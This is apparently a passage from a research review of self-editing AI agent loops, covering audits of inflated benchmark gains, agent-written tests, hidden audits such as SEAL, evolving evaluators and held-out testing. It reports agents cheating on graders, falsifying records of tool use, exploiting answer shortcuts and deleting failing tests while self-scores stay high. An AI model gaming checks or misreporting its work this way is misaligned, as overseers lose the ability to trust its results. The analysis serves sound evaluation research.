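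The agent could not see the checker's code. Hiding it made cheating less frequent, but the check still relied on records written by code that the agent could edit. The loop rewards an edit that fools the check whether or not the agent meant to cheat, and the agent's intent here is unclear. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a more structured record format, which is a normal thing for a programmer to do.

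*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not test adversarial Goodhart because its models were too weak to manipulate a metric. Agents now do so often enough to measure. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

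Even a low rate of edits that exploit the evaluator matters in a self-editing loop, because the loop selects for high scores. If each edit had a 1% chance of exploiting the evaluator, a search of 80 edits would have a 55% chance of including at least one that did, and the acceptance rule would probably keep it.

### An audit of the largest gains

Zeng and colleagues audited the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks with three models (GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna). They examined agents from their own runs on three of the benchmarks, and on the other nine they gave the models the prompts and skill documents published with GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite. SkillOpt-Lite's developers had also reported large gains on SpreadsheetBench, of 36 to 45 points, compared with 29 to 38 in the audit's own runs.

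An edited prompt or skill may contain dozens of instructions, so the researchers tried to isolate the one that mattered most. A language model flagged instructions that could explain the gain, and the researchers checked each one by hand against how the benchmark awards marks. They wrote the most likely one as a single rule before running any test with it, and did not revise it after seeing the results. They tested the rule by adding it to the unedited agent.

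Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, the single rule, usually one sentence long, recovered a median of 90% of that gain.

This result does not by itself show that the gains are artefacts. On PUPA, a privacy benchmark, the rule was to leave personal details out of requests sent to an outside model. It recovered roughly all of the gain, and it is the behaviour the benchmark is meant to encourage. The researchers found no flaw in the evaluations for PUPA, ALFWorld or HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, which together account for 9 of the 27 combinations. The one-rule test shows that a single behaviour is enough to produce the gain, but not whether that behaviour is worth having. The researchers tested that by repairing the evaluations.

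The researchers repaired flaws in eight benchmarks. Where the version released with a method departed from the official evaluation, they restored the official one. Where a grader required particular wording, they graded by meaning instead, accepting an answer if it matched the reference exactly or if two language models both accepted it after seeing only the question, the reference and the answer. Across the 22 combinations of model and benchmark that they rescored, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

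The table shows percentages for GPT-5.6 Luna. DocVQA contains questions about document images, and HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Benchmark | Unedited | Edited | Unedited plus one rule | Unedited, repaired grading | Edited, repaired grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 35.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 11.5 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
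| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.0 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| OfficeQA | 35.5 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| DocVQA | 73.1 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| SearchQA | 63.9 | 73.0 | 70.2 | 89.8 | 89.6 |
| HotpotQA | 51.2 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 89.2 |

On SpreadsheetBench, the repair hardly changed the edited agent's score but nearly doubled the unedited agent's. The unedited agent could already do most of these tasks, but the flawed grader had failed to credit it.

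LiveMathematicianBench had a different kind of flaw. Its multiple-choice questions ask for the strongest statement that can be proved, and 85 of the 177 published questions include an option meaning "one of the other options is correct, but a stronger result can be proved." This option is the right answer in all 85. The skill released with SkillOpt-Lite tells models to choose it by default, so they can answer these questions correctly without doing any mathematics. The skill's entire gain came from these questions. No model improved on the 60 test questions without the option, and the table's repaired columns include only those 60.

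Some repaired benchmarks left little room for improvement. On AIME 2025, GPT-5.4 nano's unedited score rose from 32.0% to 85.8% once the grader could read its answers, so the edited agent's reported gain of 55 points could not have been a gain in mathematical ability. But a baseline this high also prevents a loop from showing how much it can improve an agent. OfficeQA is a fairer test because its repaired baselines leave 35 to 39 points to gain. Zeng and colleagues reran GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite on OfficeQA, using the repaired evaluation from the start, and the largest gain was 1.4 points.

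### Gains that survived the audit

On HotpotQA, 5 to 8 points of the gain remained after the grading was repaired. New GEPA runs under the repaired grading gained 3.5 to 8.9 points, and the agents found about 10 percentage points more of the supporting articles. On HoVer, the gains of 8 to 13 points also came from better searching. A single rule recovered only 43% of the gain for GPT-5.4 nano and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so editing had added several useful strategies to their prompts. But for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one instruction to name the entities whose pages were still missing recovered 91%.

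On LiveMathematicianBench the rule recovered at most 51% of the gain, even though the gain was an artefact, because the models often ignored the bare instruction. With the rule, GPT-5.4 nano chose the stronger-result option on 4% of the questions where that option was correct, compared with 67% with the full skill. The skill gave a reason for choosing the option and repeated the instruction just before the final answer. The loop had found both a shortcut and a wording that made the model use it. A failed one-rule test therefore doesn't prove that a gain is real.

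The largest gains that the audit did not attribute to a flawed evaluator came from editing code. On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness and AHE raised the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna by 16 to 32 points. The initial harness had kept only the last two steps of the agent's history, and a run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. As with SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, much of the gain depended on a poor starting harness. Even so, an agent is better at household tasks when it remembers what it has done, and the gain was large enough for a noisy loop to find easily.

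### Is learning the answer format a real improvement?

A defender of these methods could object that Zeng and colleagues dismiss formatting too quickly. Software that reads an agent's output may need a bare number, and an agent that supplies one is then more useful than an agent that wraps it in a sentence. Self-editing agents are meant partly to discover such unstated requirements from failed runs.

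This is right when the agent will be used with the same software that graded it. If a company's program accepts only integers, the edited agent in the AIME row would give that company four times as many usable answers. But the improvement is in formatting, and reporting it as better mathematics would be misleading. The comparison must also be fair. The OfficeQA version released with SkillOpt-Lite had dropped the official instruction to answer with a bare value. The loop's edits restored that instruction, and under the official evaluation the unedited agent did just as well as the edited one.

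The objection fails when the format matters only for grading. In 151 of the 281 SpreadsheetBench test tasks, the instructions ask for a formula. Even the repaired grader compares only values, so an agent that types in the computed number still passes. With the two stronger models, AHE gained 11 to 13 points on these tasks and only 3 to 4 on the rest. If a user asks for a formula and gets a fixed number, that number is out of date as soon as an input changes. The edit raises the agent's score while making it worse at following instructions, and the repaired grader does not detect this.

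### Flaws that hide ability

A flawed evaluator can also make good agents look worse. Repairing 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. Buchanan and colleagues had used automated checks and a language-model judge to look for problems such as overspecified instructions, tests that miss part of what they should check, and environments that change when outside software is updated. On the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens used in failed attempts had gone into work that proved solvable after the repairs.

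Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on the two versions, and the ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). This is more reassuring for someone choosing between very different agents than for a self-editing loop, which compares two versions of the same agent that may differ by only a few points. If no agent could pass the 28 defective tasks, an edit worth 6 points on every kind of task would raise the measured score by only 4.1, and a loop would need about twice as many evaluations to detect it.

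Time limits can hide ability in the same way. When Buchanan and colleagues kept an OpenAI model fixed and switched its harness from Codex to Terminus 2, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget per task closed the gap. Zeng and colleagues scored one set of Terminal-Bench runs under both the original time limits and a two-hour limit. The longer limit raised average success from 39.7% to 49.2%, and success on one task from 4.8% to 41.4%. A faster agent can therefore look more capable, as with SICA's five-minute limit.

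### Checking a suspicious gain

When inspection reveals a flaw in the evaluator, the researcher should fix it and rescore both the incumbent and the candidate. On SpreadsheetBench, rescoring only the candidate would not have revealed the problem, because the candidate's score barely changed after the repair. If the gain disappears, the researcher can rerun the loop with the repaired evaluator to see whether the loop can find anything better.

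Testing one edit at a time helps locate the cause. The researcher adds the suspected edit alone to the unedited agent, as Zeng and colleagues did, and removes it from the finished agent. If removing one line about answer format eliminates most of a 20-point gain, the other edits probably contributed little. This test can miss shortcuts that depend on several instructions together, as on LiveMathematicianBench.

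Reading the diff, the line-by-line record of what an edit changed, takes little effort and requires no new runs. It exposed the cheating agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The lines most worth reading are those that affect the evaluator's input, such as logging, output format and any files the tests use. A comment in the code may give an innocent reason for a change, so the reader has to work out how the change affects the score.

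A second grader should use different evidence from the first, and the agent should not be able to edit that evidence. For example, a record of tool calls kept outside the agent's own code would have exposed the false reports of tool use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a language model read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions and flag anything that breaks the rules. AISI treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The US standards agency NIST uses a similar tool to find agents that solved tasks with information they were not supposed to have, and has people confirm each detection. The second grader's verdicts should not feed back into the loop, because the proposer could then learn to write edits that satisfy it too.

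## What happens when the agent also writes its own tests?

A grader with a fixed flaw, like the one that treated every spreadsheet formula as an empty cell, at least applies the same standard to every version of an agent. An agent that can also edit its tests changes the standard as it goes. Suppose the bug-fixing agent misreads an issue and thinks a discount applies only to orders above $100, when it should apply from $100 upwards. It writes code with that rule and a test with a $150 order, which passes. Later, it assumes another test that keeps failing is out of date and deletes it. An honest programmer could do the same, and the score would stay high whether or not the code worked.

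*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, separates two problems with agent-written tests. The tests can repeat the mistakes in the agent's code, and when the tests change, a higher score may only reflect a different standard. Developers still have a good reason to let agents write tests because, as Guo and colleagues point out, open-ended tasks rarely come with a full specification, and nobody can rewrite one after every edit.

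Guo and colleagues call the resulting discrepancy the verifier-deployment gap. Let V(π) be a policy π's score on the agent's own tests, and Y(π) its average score in an evaluation the agent never sees. The gap exists when V stays high while Y is low, falling or unable to recover. The difference V − Y would mean little, because V is typically a pass rate between 0 and 1 and Y is in the units of the task.

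### Perfect scores and lost games

To measure the gap, Guo and colleagues gave each model a weak Atari-playing policy (policy.py) and a set of tests (tests.py). In each of ten rounds, the model read the code and the test results and submitted new versions of both files. The researchers then scored the final policy on five hidden seeds, with six complete games per seed. The hidden games also differed from those the agent could see. For example, they sometimes repeated the previous action instead of using the one the policy chose.

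Seven models played five games each. All 35 combinations ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the final policies scored below random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself full marks on every game:

| Game | Random play | Human | GPT-5.5's final policy | Its self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 | 1.00 |
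| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 | 1.00 |

Six of the 15 are Pong policies that lost every point, which is only slightly worse than random play. The hidden changes to the games also explain some of the gap, since even careful tests on the ordinary version could have missed their effect. And a pass rate of 1.00 may mean only that the policy returned a legal move in every test, not that it played well. So the experiment is strong evidence that the agents' self-scores were a poor guide to how well the policies played, though only weak evidence that the agents wrote dishonest tests.

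Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can end up with a bad policy. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a useful policy, even though its tests already pass. The Pong policies that lost every point may be examples. In a failure to retain, the agent finds a good policy but loses it in later edits. One unprotected run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Breakout reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00. An acceptance rule can prevent a failure to retain, but it doesn't help if the model never proposes a good policy.

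### A sealed audit

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent keeps its own tests and can use them for debugging, but they no longer decide which version survives. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new policy and new tests, and the system checks that they are valid.
2. A separate audit program plays both the incumbent and the candidate on hidden game instances, which overlap neither with the agent's own tests nor with the final evaluation. The average scores are b for the incumbent and c for the candidate.
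3. The audit calculates how large a drop it will tolerate, δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|), where ρ is a fraction of the incumbent's score and δ_min is a minimum.
4. The system accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − δ. Otherwise it restores the incumbent's policy and tests.
5. The agent learns only whether the system accepted or rejected its edit.

For example, with ρ = 0.1 and δ_min = 0.5, an incumbent that scores 12.7 has a slack of 1.27, so a candidate needs at least 11.43. The minimum slack, δ_min, matters when the incumbent scores close to zero, because a tenth of its score would be almost nothing.

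SEAL thus blocks clear regressions but, unlike PACE and SAGE, does not require improvement. The slack allows performance to decline slowly, because each accepted policy becomes the baseline for the next comparison. With a 10% slack, ten edits that each just met the limit would leave 35% of the original score. Also comparing each candidate with the best earlier version would prevent these losses from accumulating.

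Restoring the tests along with the policy when an edit is rejected prevents the agent from keeping tests it wrote to suit that edit. The one-bit, yes-or-no answer is consistent with the limits on revealed scores derived by Dwork and colleagues.

Guo and colleagues also give a formal reason for wanting outside evidence. Let α be the probability that a rule rejects a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, and β the probability that it accepts one that is worse. If the rule uses only evidence that the agent can see, then

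α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

P₊ and P₋ are the probability distributions of that evidence for sound and harmful candidates, respectively. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Acceptance is one such event, with probability 1 − α for sound candidates and β for harmful ones, so 1 − α − β cannot exceed TV.

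Suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and that 98% of sound edits pass them but so do 90% of harmful ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the evidence for sound and harmful edits is then 0.08, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.92. Accepting every edit that passes would reject 2% of sound edits (α) and accept 90% of harmful ones (β). A stricter rule could lower β, but α would rise by at least as much. Unlike the theorem that no automatic check can be right about every program, this bound can't be applied without an estimate of TV. If the agent's tests failed for most harmful edits and still passed for most sound ones, TV would be large and the bound would allow both error rates to be low.

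### Does the audit or the rollback do the work?

Guo and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by tightening the agent's own tests. One version of the loop allowed only changes that made the tests stricter. Another required the policy to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, with three seeds for each model, both versions did worse than no protection for four of the six models. An agent can add strict tests of the wrong thing, or beat a trivial baseline while losing skills it already had.

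SEAL scored higher than no protection for all six models. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 30.0 with SEAL and 7.9 without protection. But scores varied widely between seeds. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 35.1 with SEAL, and its best and worst seeds were 52 points apart. The loops also did not all receive the same number of proposals, so some of the difference could have come from extra search.

A second comparison on Breakout, which Guo and colleagues call a pilot, gave each loop the same number of proposals. It also included a loop that used the agent's own tests to accept or reject edits. After a rejection, this loop restored the previous policy and tests.

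| Model | No protection | Own tests with rollback | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Average loss since the run's peak | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Rollback based on the agent's own tests produced 6.2 of the 7.7 points that SEAL gained, or about 80%. The hidden audit added the other 1.5 points, but without a measure of spread, we can't tell whether that gain was due to chance. The loops found policies of similar quality, with average peaks of 14.6, 14.4 and 15.8, so the protected loops finished higher mainly because they kept their best policies.

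The audit looks far more important in the earlier comparison. For the five models with complete results, the agent's own tests with rollback averaged 9.6, no better than the 9.8 without protection, while SEAL averaged 21.6. GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 with its own tests and rollback in that experiment and 19.9 in the matched one. The audit's contribution could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 12 points. The lower figure deserves more weight because it comes from the fairer comparison. It supports the more modest advice to keep old versions and be ready to return to them, but not Guo and colleagues' conclusion that reliable self-improvement requires a signal outside the agent's control.

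The evidence for keeping the audit's scores secret is also only suggestive. When the audit revealed its scores, the final result was lower than under SEAL for five models and the same for the sixth. If secrecy made no difference, SEAL would score higher in all five untied comparisons about one time in 32. But all five differences are less than half the gap between SEAL's best and worst seeds.

A harmful edit can also pass an audit. In a longer SEAL run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the second accepted edit raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden deployment score from 17.6 to 13.8. The system rejected all 19 later candidates, so the run finished at 13.8, only slightly above the 12.2 of the unprotected run.

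Lu calls for an allowance for mismatch between the evaluation and real use. This can be written G ≥ μ − b, where G is the gain in real use, μ is the expected gain in the evaluation, and b is the allowance, which needs its own justification. Taken at face value, the scores in this run give G = −3.8 and μ = 1.5, so b would have to be at least 5.3 points. With an allowance that large, the 1.5-point gain on the audit would have been no reason to expect an improvement.

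Guo and colleagues also tested SEAL on three other games with four models. It improved the final score in nine of the 12 comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. Some of the gains were large, such as GPT-5.5's rise from 272 to 640 on Space Invaders, but others were small compared with the variation between seeds. In both ties, the model lost every point at Pong with or without SEAL, so the audit had no good policy to protect.

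### Evaluators that improve along with the agent

SEAL keeps its audit fixed, but *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed evaluator eventually holds an agent back. For some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, no benchmark can score the result directly. There is plenty of data on how people review papers, so a fixed AI reviewer could score them instead. But in one of the paper's experiments, the writing agent learned to satisfy such a reviewer completely. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers and could no longer tell a better writer from a worse one.

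The Red Queen Gödel Machine builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine's archive of agents. Each entry contains agents that do the task, evaluators, and a meta-agent that can edit all of them. The system divides the search into epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges the work of every agent that depends on it.
2. Meanwhile, rival evaluators judge examples from an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
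3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over. The incumbent wins ties.
4. If the evaluator changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one and rescores old agents only when the search returns to them.

The anchor score is a deliberately cautious estimate of an evaluator's accuracy. For an evaluator with S correct and F incorrect judgments, it is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which represents the evaluator's plausible accuracy. An evaluator that is right in 8 out of 10 cases scores 0.53, while one that is right in 75 out of 100 scores 0.67, so a short lucky streak is not enough for an evaluator to be selected.

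Deleting the old evaluator's scores addresses the survey's second problem. Otherwise, a paper-writing agent with a 90% acceptance rate under a lenient reviewer could wrongly outrank one with a 70% rate under a strict reviewer. Scores that never depended on the old evaluator, such as test results, remain.

Iacob and colleagues can also add pressure against known weaknesses. In the paper-writing experiment, they collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score then became

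p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ and p₋ are its accuracy on papers that people accepted and rejected, and r is the share of the collected AI-written papers that it rejects. The formula assumes that all the collected papers deserved rejection. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, about 30%, whereas the baseline reviewer had favoured AI-written ones. But its accuracy on human decisions was 80%, against 84% before this change and 88% for the baseline. Equal acceptance rates would also be fair only if the two groups of papers were equally good.

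### Did the evolving evaluators help?

Iacob and colleagues compared the Red Queen Gödel Machine with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine whose evaluator stayed fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, the Red Queen Gödel Machine's coding agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) at low reasoning effort, against 21 (75.0%) for the baseline's agent. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166. Each method was run only once per benchmark, so run-to-run variance was not measured.

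The records of the DeepSWE search also cast doubt on the explanation. The system changed its code reviewer 11 times, and the winning coding agent appeared after the third change. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The last reviewer accepted only 20.8% of failing patches, but it also rejected 65% of correct ones. Evolving the reviewer probably helped the winning agent only indirectly, if at all. Of the accepted patches that changed code, 83% altered shared code or both roles, so work on the reviewer may have led to edits that also improved the coder.

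The difference is larger for paper writing. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of the baseline writer's papers and 38.8% of those from the Red Queen Gödel Machine's writer after a similar amount of search. The best writer from the full search reached 40.5%. One of the four reviewers had evolved in the same search as the winning writers, but the best writer's lead is about as large without that reviewer, at 43.7% against 25.7%. The new writer is clearly better at convincing AI reviewers, including ones that did not evolve alongside it. No human experts read the papers, so it is unknown whether they are better science.

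For mathematical proofs, by contrast, which system scores higher depends on the choice of graders. The evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline. When Iacob and colleagues left out the grader that had evolved alongside the prover, the prover averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08. With only 20 problems and standard errors of about 0.4 points, neither difference is strong evidence that one system is better.

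These experiments contradict Guo and colleagues less directly than they might seem to. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets evaluators change, but it chooses them with labels that the agents cannot edit. Iacob and colleagues warn that evaluators would drift if this anchor were weak or biased.

Another way to detect drift is to compare a changing evaluator with human judgment and try it on agents that had no part in the changes. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that agreement with people rose from 81% to 89% as tasks and checks evolved. Two models that had not driven the changes scored 26.9 and 24.0 points lower, a drop similar to that of the models that had. A change in score can therefore reflect a change in the difficulty of the tests.

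### Without labels

Some systems try to improve an evaluator without using labels to update it. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) alternately revises the prompts of a solver, which does the task, and a grader, which scores the answers. The researchers used a labelled validation set to choose the final versions, but report similar results without that step. Over three seeds, the solver's score on held-out questions from Finance Agent Benchmark rose from 92.8% to 96.5%, compared with 94.4% for GEPA with a fixed grader. When two answers differed in quality, the grader agreed with the benchmark's own evaluator on which was better 75.0% of the time, up from 67.9%.

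It is less clear that the better grader caused the better solver. On SpreadsheetBench, the solver gained 12.1 points while the grader's agreement rose by only 0.9. When Gao and colleagues started from deliberately harmful prompts on the finance benchmark, the solver gained 4.7 points and the grader 0.8. Their update agent could also inspect the finished work and search the web for good practice, and either may have contributed more than the grader's scores. Still, the gains on held-out tasks are evidence that an agent's loop need not go wrong just because its evaluator can change.

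*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptation of the Red Queen Gödel Machine that works without labels. On AutomationBench, a set of office workflow tasks, it passed 33.7%, against 31.8% for an adapted Huxley-Gödel Machine with a fixed evaluator. That 1.9-point difference is about the size of the variation between the three runs. On a set of banking tasks, both systems passed 41.2%. The adaptation had only three rounds per task and started afresh on each task, so this is a limited test of a system built for long searches.

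Their own method, Verify by Doing, gives the evaluator tools to inspect what the agent produced, such as the cells of a workbook or the saved state of an application. The method passed 37.0% of the AutomationBench tasks and 49.5% of the banking tasks. Freezing the evaluator lowered these scores to 35.4% and 47.1%, and preventing it from making new inspections lowered them further, to 34.3% and 46.0%. In terms of the bound, inspecting the actual result makes good and bad candidates easier to tell apart. On AutomationBench, the method rejected 89.3% of the edits that made the agent's output worse.

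A search that used the benchmark's real scores had pass rates of 42.6% and 56.4%. It selected outputs by the same scores later used to evaluate them, so it is more an upper bound than a fair comparison. Part of the remaining gap comes from mistakes that inspection cannot fix. In one finance task, the evaluator found the right file but mistook its save time for a business date, and chose an output that failed.

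## Do the gains hold on tasks the agent was not improved on?

Even a perfect evaluator measures an agent's performance only on the tasks in its test set. Suppose the bug-fixing agent adds a note with the exact command for running Django's tests. The agent will fix more Django bugs, and an accurate grader will record the gain, but the note is useless in any other project. To learn how much of a gain carries over, researchers have to test the agent on tasks that played no part in improving it.

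### Four kinds of test

What such a test can show depends on what is new in it.

1. New random seeds. The tasks stay the same but their starting conditions change, such as where a cup stands on a table. An agent that has memorised one sequence of moves will fail.
2. Unseen tasks from the same benchmark. These expose edits that suit particular tasks. They do not expose edits that suit the benchmark as a whole, such as its answer format, because the new tasks share it.
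3. A different benchmark, with other kinds of work, other tools and usually another grader.
4. A different model in the same harness. This checks whether the edits merely made up for one model's weaknesses.

The last test is demanding, but it cannot replace the others. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent kept its gains on SWE-bench when it ran with other models, but those runs used the same 200 tasks that had guided the search.

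Gains tend to shrink as test conditions differ more from those the agent was improved under. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a harness for AI research work that evolved on three system-optimisation tasks. The harness raised the average score by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind. The gain was 0.03 with a different model, GPT-5.5, and there was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

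### When a held-out set becomes a validation set

Tasks are held out only as long as no decision about the agent depends on their scores. Once the loop uses those scores to accept or reject edits, the tasks become a validation set. The agent's final score on them is then too high, even if the proposer never saw the tasks, because the loop has kept the edits that did well on them.

Gains can be much larger on reused tasks than on separate ones. In one experiment in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), the gain on a reused validation set reached 24.4 points. On a separate test set, the gain peaked at 5.1 points and had become a loss of 2.2 points by the tenth round. The paper's acceptance rule, TRUST, requires stronger evidence when it reuses tasks from earlier rounds. The researcher has to choose how much stronger, and the rule's guarantee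 holds only if that allowance covers the true bias from reuse. Using fresh tasks in every round would avoid the problem, but an agent rarely has a steady supply of them, as ZayxShawn points out.

In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues call the tasks hidden from the proposer "held-out" and write that they are "used only by the automatic promotion gate". That gate is the rule that decides which edits stay, so these are validation tasks. Using "held-out" this way is common. In *NLPG* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, a candidate must pass "held-out validation" before it replaces the incumbent.

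The table gives the pass rates for Self-Harness, in percent, before and after the edits.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks whose traces the proposer saw | Tasks used only by the acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
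| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5 → 58.2 | 34.8 → 40.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1 → 42.5 | 18.2 → 39.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5 | 53.7 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7 → 62.8 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| AppWorld | GLM-5 | 47.8 → 92.2 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

All nine harnesses improved on both groups, but this is less impressive because the rule rejects any edit that lowers either score. The size of the gains is more informative. The percentages for the Terminal-Bench tasks in the last column correspond to 21 tasks with two attempts each. If 26% of these tasks changed result between two runs, as in the earlier robot example, the difference between two harnesses would have a standard deviation of about 8 points from chance alone. A loop that picks among several candidates could get much of a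 14-point gain from luck. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified is one extra success in 66 attempts.

Luck cannot account for the largest gains on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications such as a payment service. The last column covers 90 AppWorld tasks, so the standard deviation is about 4 points, and two of the models gained 24 and 37. It is less clear how much of these gains would carry over to other settings. One of GLM-5's edits makes the agent read every page of a list of records before acting, which is good practice in almost any application. Another is an instruction to leave the answer empty when a task only calls for an action, which is an AppWorld convention. Both edits help on AppWorld tasks the agent has never seen, so testing on more AppWorld tasks could not distinguish the general improvement from the benchmark-specific one.

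### Scoring every round afterwards

*Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) shows how to keep test results out of the improvement process. The researchers improved a system that controls a two-armed robot in simulation, through edits to its system prompt and a library of skills written as code. They used 22 tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a towel, each with five fixed starting conditions for development.

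In each round, a coding model studied the failures and proposed edits. A candidate edit advanced only if average success over all 110 development episodes rose and no task lost more than one success out of five. The system then merged the candidates that passed and tested the merged version by the same rule, since edits that work separately can conflict. Self-Harness also merges accepted edits, but its published algorithm installs the merged harness without first applying the rule to it.

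After 15 rounds, Wang, Jiang and colleagues froze the saved system from every round and scored each one on ten new starting conditions per task. These scores were produced only after the loop had ended, so they could not affect which edits survived, which version the researchers reported or when they stopped. Success rose from 28.6% after the first round to 95.0% after the last. With 220 episodes per measurement, that rise is too large to be due to chance.

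The largest jump in score between rounds, from 43.2% to 73.6%, followed a change to the prompt that made the agent act on its current estimates instead of repeatedly asking for new observations. In two rounds, the number of successes fell by one after an edit that had passed the development checks.

This result is clean, but it comes from the mildest of the four tests. Objects moved by up to about three centimetres and the camera by a few millimetres, while the tasks stayed the same. Four of the 22 tasks come closer to a test on unseen tasks, because their failures never prompted an edit. Successes on those four rose from 8 out of 40 to 38 out of 40. But their results still helped decide which edits were accepted, so they were validation tasks. Grasping a plate, a task outside the main 22, reached 10 successes out of 10 in rounds 10 and 11 and later dropped to 6.

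The final system also succeeded in all 30 trials on a physical robot, ten on each of three tasks, after calibration without task-specific tuning. The study included only one improvement run, so it shows that this system improved but not how reliably the method works. The proposer, Fable 5.1, was also a different model from the one controlling the robot, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The same protocol works with unseen tasks. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) randomly splits each benchmark in half, runs every task five times, and measures each round on the second half. The agents that write the edits do not receive the scores or traces from that half.

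### A test on unseen tasks that found no gain

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (July 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 training, 10 validation and 34 test tasks. They ran AHE, one of the harness-editing methods that Zeng and colleagues studied, on the training tasks, after switching off the part of it that looks for ready-made harnesses tuned to the benchmark. They then chose the version with the best validation score and scored it on the test tasks.

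| Model | Initial harness | Evolved harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 | 0.0 |

Whether this counts against self-editing depends on how small a gain the experiment could have detected. Each score is an average over two runs on 34 tasks. If 26% of tasks change result between runs, the difference between two harnesses has a standard deviation of √(0.26/(2 × 34)), or 6.2 points, for one model and 3.6 points for the average of three models. A true difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations to be detected reliably, so the average gain would have to be around 10 points.

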